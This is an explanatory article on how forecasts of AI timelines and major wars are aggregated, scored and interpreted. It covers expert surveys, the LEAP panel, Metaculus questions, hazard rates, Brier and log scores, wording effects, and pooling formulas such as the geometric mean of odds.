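# Aggregated forecasts of transformative AI and major wars: what they measure, how they are combined and how accurate they have been

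## What is an aggregated forecast?

An aggregated forecast, or aggregate, is one forecast computed from the forecasts of several people or computer models. People use aggregates mostly for events without a good statistical record, where forecasters have to rely largely on judgement. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has no past arrivals to count. Major wars are so rare and so unlike one another that counting them helps only a little.

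Suppose five people each estimate the probability that an event happens by the end of 2035, and they answer 5%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 80%. The mean is 36%, and the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, is 30%. Either can serve as the aggregate, and other formulas give different results.

The 36% combines five people's probabilities for the event and is not the share of the group that expects it. Only one of the five thinks the event more likely than not, and nobody answered 36%; the nearest answers are 30% and 45%. The aggregate also doesn't show how much the five disagree, since it would have been the same if all of them had answered 36%.

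### Where aggregates come from

Most published aggregates about AI come from four kinds of source, including expert surveys and standing expert panels. In an expert survey, researchers question a large sample of a profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In a standing expert panel, organisers question the same people repeatedly to see who has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute launched one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its monthly questions go to about 340 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, to 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and to 1,400 members of the American public.

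On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone with an account can enter a probability or a date, change it at any time, and earn a score when the question resolves, meaning that events have settled the answer under rules written in advance. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median of its users' forecasts, which it calls the Community Prediction. Its question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, had drawn nearly 2,000 responses, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

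On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 36 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 36% likely. Trading combines their judgments, whereas other methods use a formula. Some markets use real money and others, such as Manifold, use play money. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that markets have a weakness for questions about AI, because a trader's money stays locked up until the question resolves, which may take decades.

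An aggregated forecast can now include predictions from AI systems as well as people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

Aggregated forecasts predate the present interest in AI. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom put a similar question to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they approached replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The survey series that Grace and colleagues continued in 2023 began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which drew on answers from 352 machine-learning researchers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on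 world events from 2011 to 2015. Five teams competed against each other and, according to the government case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, against a benchmark group whose forecasts the organisers combined by simple average. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered more than a million forecasts on over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), by team members Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. Metaculus started in 2015.

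### Timelines and median dates

A forecast for a fixed deadline is a single probability, but a full forecast of when something will happen is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date of the event. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, whose height in any year is the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve never falls, and it stays below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

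The years in which the curve passes 25%, 50% and 75% are enough to convey its shape. The 50% point is the median date. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

A median date divides a forecaster's probability in half, though readers tend to take it as a prediction that the event will happen in that year. The year itself may be quite unlikely. Alexander's median is 2034, but his cumulative probability rises by 25 percentage points over the seven years from 2028 to 2034, so if the rise is even, 2034 itself gets less than 4%. The years before 2028 have far more probability per year. He also places a quarter of his probability beyond 2045, so an arrival in 2050, or none at all, would not show that he was wrong to choose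 2034 as his median.

Like single probabilities, timelines from several forecasters need to be combined. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes one of the simplest methods, which is to take the median of the forecasters' medians. Grace and colleagues averaged whole curves and found a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A mean of individual dates is more easily distorted by extreme answers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081, since respondents could name any year from the survey date up to 5000. Both figures exclude the 4% who answered "never".

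Some timelines depend on a condition that is left out when they are repeated. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the LEAP experts' median date for AGI as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The threshold is high, since the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But these dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the unconditional chance would reach 50% only in the later 2050s, more than five years after the headline date. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions and draws a straight line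 between the published points.

### Hazard rates

A probability means little without the period it covers, and forecasters choose different periods. A 10% chance of war within five years is hard to compare directly with a 20% chance within ten. Converting both to a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet, puts them on the same scale.

Suppose that the hazard is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The probability P that the event happens at some point in the T years is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^T. Solving for h gives

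h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The five forecasters' 36% covers the nine years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035, so h = 1 − 0.64^(1/9), or about 4.8% a year. Dividing 36% by nine gives 4%, which is too low because each year's risk applies only if the event hasn't already happened. For the two war forecasts, the formula gives 2.1% and 2.2% a year, so they imply nearly the same annual risk even though the second sounds twice as high.

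The conversion also helps in interpreting changes in an aggregate over time. If four years pass without the event and the five people still estimate the hazard at 4.8% a year, their aggregate should fall from 36% to about 22%, because only five years remain before the deadline. If it is still 36%, the implied hazard has risen to 8.5% a year. On a question with a fixed deadline, forecasters may therefore have become more worried even if the aggregate hasn't changed, and a fall may only reflect the time that has passed.

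A constant hazard is often a poor simplification for a technology under development. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave human-level machine intelligence a 1.2% chance of arriving by 2025, 5% by 2030, 42.2% by 2055 and 49.7% by 2060. These forecasts imply that the hazard more than triples, from about 0.8% a year in the late 2020s to 2.7% a year in the late 2050s.

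### Calibration and scores

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies: of the events to which they give 20%, about 20% happen. To measure this, sort a forecaster's N predictions into groups that share the same stated probability. If group k has n_k predictions at probability p_k, and a share q_k of those events happened, the calibration score is

K = (1/N) × Σ n_k (p_k − q_k)²

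and zero is perfect. Calibration belongs to a record of many forecasts. One event that had a 36% chance and then happened tells us very little about whether 36% was right.

The Brier score works on single forecasts as well as on long records. With f for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is the mean squared error, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*:

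B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better. If the event in the opening example happens, the aggregate of 36% scores (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41. If it does not, the aggregate scores 0.36² = 0.13. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Published Brier scores come in two versions, which differ by a factor of two on yes-or-no questions. IARPA's tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scale ran from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues describe that rule and illustrate it with a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would still be Syria's president at the end of 2016, and he was. Their formula gives 0.32, but they print 0.16, which is the score on the 0-to-1 scale.

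The logarithmic score looks only at the probability p that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

L = ln(p)

Here a higher score is better, and the maximum is zero. The 36% forecast scores ln(0.36) = −1.02 if the event happens and ln(0.64) = −0.45 if it does not. For a question about a date, p is the forecaster's probability density at the date the event occurred.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
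|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 45% | 0.303 | 0.203 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.475 | 0.195 | −1.37 | −0.57 |
| Score of the mean forecast, 36% | 0.410 | 0.130 | −1.02 | −0.45 |

The mean forecast scores better than the five forecasters do on average, whether or not the event happens. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how much the group knows. Under the Brier score, the gain is 0.065 in both cases, which is exactly the variance of the five forecasts, so averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more. The mean can still score worse than some individuals. If the event happens, it scores much worse than the person who said 80%.

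The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if wrong. The same move worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02 if the forecaster is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which is a good reason to be careful with very small probabilities of very large events.

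Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property, such as Metaculus's example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they placed on the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

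A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the 50% days, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a "refinement" score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among events given the same probability. The second forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes more generally that a forecast that never varies can be perfectly calibrated and still have no resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will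 not. For example, a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of major wars as the probability for every year could stay calibrated for a century without ever warning of a war.

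## What do questions about AI timelines measure?

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what would count as the event. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review with nine predictions for the following year, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Benaich marks the old predictions in each new edition. This time he recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will anyone score the AGI 2027 prediction?"), "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so it is unclear what Benaich will check it against.

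Most forecasters state a definition, but the definitions differ so much that someone could reasonably believe two forecasts whose dates are decades apart. Lee compares the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gives 2028 for an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. For "weakly general AI" (question 3479), a single software system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person would find easy:

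- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former competition in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun in a sentence refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
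- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

It also has to be one system, not a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. A company could still fine-tune one model on exactly these tasks, and the result might meet the question's wording without being general in any ordinary sense.

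The "general AI" question (5121) has harder tests, although each is within reach of at least some humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the Metaculus criteria. The system must:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
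- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

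Either question resolves by whichever of these comes first: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system qualifies, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The date used is the day the public first learns of the system and its abilities.

These details affect the forecast dates. Language models already handle the SAT and the pronoun puzzles, so the weak question now depends mainly on the Turing test, the video game, and whether someone tries both on one system. An AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot's hands would not satisfy the general question, though one good demonstration with the model car is enough for the robotics requirement. The system does not have to be cheap or on sale, and none of the tests involves working on a project for weeks.

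In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028. About 1,700 forecasters had contributed, and the middle half of the probability ran from November 2026 to March 2032. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2025) had a median of June 2033 in October 2025, with the middle half running from October 2028 to June 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that this median was still about 2033 in early 2026. The harder tests for general AI therefore make its median roughly five years later.

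Manifold's traders had an expected date of 2036 for the same event in April 2026. This does not necessarily conflict with the Metaculus median of 2033, because Manifold's figure is a mean. The upper quartile of the Metaculus distribution is 12 years after the median and the lower quartile is less than five years before it, so its mean would also be later than 2033. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders.

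Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasts on platforms lean towards early dates because platforms have to replace a broad idea with something they can check, and narrower targets are easier to reach. This seems right for the weak question but is less clear for the general one, which has a robotics requirement that many definitions of AGI lack.

### Every task, every occupation, faster growth

AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, sets a much higher threshold. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as office work. Respondents have to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. The group's other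 threshold, full automation of labor (FAOL), is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, again as a matter of feasibility.

The label HLMI causes some confusion because it is older than this definition. Müller and Bostrom used it for an easier threshold, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues quote Müller and Bostrom's definition alongside the dates from the 2023 survey, but the survey's respondents were estimating when machines could do every task.

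Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effects. The original definition, a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, is hard to check against data, so forecasters often substitute a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour, as Sarma and colleagues note. If the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration means growth of about 30% a year, which would double the economy in less than three years instead of about 23.

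Growth has the advantage that statistical offices already measure it, but it depends on much more than AI. Regulation, energy shortages or slow adoption could hold growth down for years after machines can do most work. AI could also become dangerous without making the economy grow that fast.

Sarma and colleagues describe a test that gives AI a score instead of setting a single threshold. It divides general intelligence into ten domains, taken from psychological research on human cognition, and compares AI with a well-educated adult in each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with large gaps in areas such as long-term memory. A forecaster could predict when a model will reach a given score, but someone would still have to decide which score counts as AGI.

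### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute built LEAP from the kinds of people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It drew up lists of highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and staff at policy institutes. With later additions, the lists came to about 4,000 people, and invitees recommended another 172. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

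Fewer than one in ten of the people on the lists took part, so the respondents may not be representative of the target group. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target group. The organisers weight the answers to correct most of this imbalance, and also give the four professions equal weight. Murphy and colleagues found that the weights made little difference to the results. That is reassuring, but weights cannot correct for differences of opinion between people who took part and otherwise similar people who did not.

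Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and written resolution criteria. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey and the median superforecaster 90. Members of the public earn $8 a survey and come mostly from the more engaged participants in the Institute's earlier studies.

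Many LEAP questions are about quantities that somebody will eventually measure, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses. Others, including the one on AGI, have no outside statistic to settle them, so the Institute uses the panel itself as the judge. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists gave the chance that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a date for that agreement. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform nine in ten professionals, measured by how professionals performed in 2025, at a limited cost.

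The experts' median of 2050 and the superforecasters' median of 2047, which the Forecasting Research Institute also reports, are therefore forecasts of when the panel will recognize a qualifying system. Recognition could come late, because a company might keep such a system for its own use for a while or because panelists could argue for years about what counts as 90% of a lawyer's tasks. It could also come too early, if a system that still falls short in a few occupations impresses most of the panel.

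According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute's launch post, the monthly surveys run through 2028, so a verdict in 2050 would probably have to come from a different panel. For a question about the weaknesses of AI systems in 2030, the Institute plans to recruit experts in similar proportions if LEAP is no longer available.

Wave 8 also included a question about the effects of AI. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks inventions by their impact on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. The superforecasters'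 averages were similar, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

LEAP first put this question to its panel in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. Among them, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

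Levels 9 and 10 together roughly match the usual definition of transformative AI, so experts give it about a 35% chance by 2040. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is loose because the Richter Scale figures are means and the AGI figures are medians. Still, it suggests that some experts think AI could change society as much as agriculture did before most of their colleagues would agree that it meets the AGI definition.

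Forecasts on a narrower question in the same wave were much earlier. Experts gave a median of 2030, and superforecasters 2028, for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms, so the panel's latest forecasts on AGI are still those from Wave 8.

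### Capability, deployment and transformation

In a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. Capability begins when a system with the relevant abilities first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment begins when those abilities become part of widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between countries become large enough to measure.

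The gaps between the stages could be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

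The table gives the newest readings for each question, with the stage that each one concerns.

| Source | What counts as the event | Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Loebner-type Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics, *Montezuma's Revenge* | June 2026 | About 1,700 | June 2028 | Capability, once public |
| Metaculus, general AI (from Sarma and colleagues) | Two-hour adversarial Turing test, model car, knowledge test, programming problems | Early 2026 | About 1,800 | About 2033 | Capability, once public |
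| Manifold, general AI | Same as Metaculus | April 2026 | 23 | 2036 (mean) | Capability, once public |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | 2047 | Capability |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Autumn 2023 | Same survey | 2116 | Capability |
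| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | April to May 2026 | Panel of about 340 | 2050, if before 2100 | Recognition of a capability already on sale |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | Same as LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Panel of 60 | 2047, if before 2100 | Recognition of a capability already on sale |

Almost all of the dates in the table are forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability. None is for deployment across the economy, so the table does not show when AI will change the job market. The one result that concerns transformation, LEAP's Richter Scale, gives probabilities for 2040 rather than a median date.

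Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would help to explain why its date is so late. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both HLMI and FAOL, so deployment should not account for the difference between the two dates unless many respondents ignored the instruction.

Real-money markets often cover narrower events, such as a single company achieving AGI. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Kalshi traders put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 at 40%, and that Polymarket traders put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. The article does not give the terms of either contract, so it is unclear, for instance, whether an announcement by OpenAI would count. It also gives the HLMI date from the 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047,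 so its other figures may also be wrong.

### How wording moves the answers

The 69-year gap between the median dates for HLMI and FAOL is hard to explain by the definitions alone. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its median date should be no later. The survey found the opposite, and the survey a year before had found an even larger gap, with medians of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

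The survey randomly assigned respondents to the two versions, so differences between the groups of researchers do not explain the gap. The versions did differ in other ways. Only the HLMI version included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. In the FAOL version, respondents first estimated when machines could take over several particular occupations, which may have reminded them of jobs that seem hard to automate. One of the LEAP researchers also doubts that "every task" and "every occupation" mean the same thing. Even so, a slight change of wording moved the median by about a lifetime.

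Forecasts also depend on whether a question asks for a probability or a number of years. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. People who received fixed years gave later timelines than people who received fixed probabilities, even though both formats ask for points on the same cumulative curve. For example, a person might say "20 years" when asked when the probability will reach 50%, but put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, when the consistent answer would be 50%.

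Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing effects within one definition can move a median by 10 to 15 years. That is two or three times the gap between the two Metaculus medians. Grace and colleagues combined both formats in their published curve, so their 2047 estimate falls between two somewhat different sets of answers.

Wording can have an enormous effect on estimates of very small probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the same institute, in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. A LEAP researcher replied that this is a known difficulty with measuring low probabilities and not typical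 of how wording affects surveys. That is fair, since probabilities like 30% or 50% are more familiar to forecasters. But the difference between the two medians is a good reason to be suspicious of any single survey figure for a remote risk.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

Bouchard's criticism was mainly about a LEAP question from the summer of 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025 and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid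 scenario.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to receive 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. In titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* the problem gets a more careful treatment. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress will really be rapid, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case, and b the share that would choose it otherwise. The share that the forecaster should expect is

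S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that p is 23%, a is 85% and b is 20%. The expected share is then 35%, which is also the best answer under squared-error scoring, the rule LEAP used for the question. Under absolute-error scoring, a forecaster with the same view of AI would do best to answer 20%, because the slower outcome is more likely.

The formula also shows that very different probabilities can produce the published 23%. With the same a and b, p would be about 5%, but if a is 60% and b is 5%, p would be about 33%. The share is guaranteed to equal the probability only when the forecaster expects the whole panel to reach the right verdict.

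Bouchard compared the question with asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Bouchard thought that anyone who gave an eruption a 51% chance would have to answer 100%, since the experts would all agree. But that person's best answer under squared-error scoring is 51%, so the method would work well for a volcano. It works badly for "rapid progress" because panelists may still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best.

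It is also unclear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. titotal argues that if the researchers themselves could describe the result as a probability, many respondents probably made the same mistake. In that case, some of the answers behind the 23% are probabilities and others are predicted shares, and nobody can separate them now.

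The LEAP researchers chose this design because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but they can count votes in 2030 and reward the panelists who predicted them well. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, added that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from that panelist's estimate of what colleagues will conclude. titotal accepted that scoring is useful but wanted a direct question about the probability of rapid progress alongside the questions the Institute can score. Asking both seems better, since most readers want the direct answer.

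By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected both the paper and its launch post, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers maintained that the error had little effect on their main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the study. The error concerned one question out of 18, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, which made it one of those that other people were most likely to quote.

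The correction did not address one of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and Bouchard feared that the descriptions would raise their expectations. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. Both points may be true, but measuring how much the descriptions influenced the answers would require a second version of the question, with less progress in its slow scenario.

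The AGI question in Wave 8 does not confuse shares with probabilities, because panelists gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that a system has met the question's standard. The Institute's summary still simplifies the result. Its heading gives 2050 as the median forecast for when AGI "will occur", and a footnote describes the date as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists instead forecast when most of them would agree that a system had met a somewhat different standard.

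## How are many probabilities combined into one?

Several people's probabilities for the same yes-or-no question can be combined with different formulas, and the aggregate depends on which one is used. The common formulas give similar results when the probabilities are in the middle of the scale, but the results can differ several-fold when some of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

### Four formulas

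The most popular aggregate is the linear pool, the weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probabilities. With n forecasters, probabilities p_i, and weights w_i that add up to 1, it is

P = Σ w_i p_i

A weighted average with equal weights is the ordinary mean, but organisers can give more weight to newer forecasts or to people with better records. When the number of forecasts is even, the median is the average of the two middle probabilities.

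The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The method multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. It is easier to calculate with logarithms, by averaging the forecasters' log odds:

L = (1/n) × Σ ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

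Log odds are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. On this scale, 1% is as far from 0.1% as 50% is from 9%.

An extremized aggregate multiplies the average log odds by a factor a greater than 1 before converting back:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aL))

This moves the probability away from 50%. The same operation works on a mean or median converted to log odds.

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. Their log odds are −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41, which average −1.39, so the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 19.9%. Multiplying −1.39 by 1.5 gives −2.09, or a probability of 11.0%. The table also shows the results if the lowest forecaster says 0.1% instead of 5%, or if the highest says 99.9% instead of 60%.

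| Method | Original five | 0.1% replaces 5% | 99.9% replaces 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.0% | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| Median | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19.9% | 10.1% | 47.7% |
| Extremized, a = 1.5 | 11.0% | 3.6% | 46.5% |

The change from 5% to 0.1% halves the geometric mean of odds and cuts the extremized aggregate by two-thirds. The mean hardly moves, and it could not fall below 24% even if the lowest forecaster said zero. Whether an aggregate should move this much depends on whether the person who said 0.1% knows something the others don't. If so, most of that information is lost in the mean. But if the person is merely overconfident, using the geometric mean of odds lets one bad forecast outweigh four reasonable ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, similarly argues that the geometric mean of odds is a good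 idea only for people willing to take extreme predictions at face value.

The two averages also correspond to different scoring rules. The mean's Brier score is better than the forecasters' average Brier score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of odds has the same property under the logarithmic score, with an improvement of 0.109 in the original example. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines five runs of an AI forecaster, notes that the argument for the mean under the Brier score doesn't carry over to averaging log odds. Neither property shows which average will score better on real questions.

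*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that log-odds averages may not add up to 100% when a question has three mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose one expert gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Averaging the log odds of each outcome separately gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which adds up to only 90%. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 45%, 45% and 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 100% corrects the total, but it gives C 15%, although both experts said 10%.

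The mean is also exactly right when one forecaster has the correct model and each is equally likely to be that forecaster. If one model gives 10% and another gives 1%, their assumptions are incompatible, and there is no reason to prefer either, the probability is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. This condition doesn't hold for most forecasters, who have usually tried to weigh several possible models already.

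*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which tests ways of combining language models' forecasts, includes another average, the harmonic mean. For the five original forecasts it is 12.5%, which implies an 87.5% chance that the event will not happen. But the harmonic mean of the five probabilities that the event will not happen is 68%. The result therefore depends on which set of probabilities is averaged. The four methods in the table do not have this problem.

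### Why an average can be too cautious

Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks for evidence. Three people then each find an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each forecasts 60%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and get 77%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 60%, because none of them can lie outside the range of the forecasts. Extremizing with a = 3 gives 77%.

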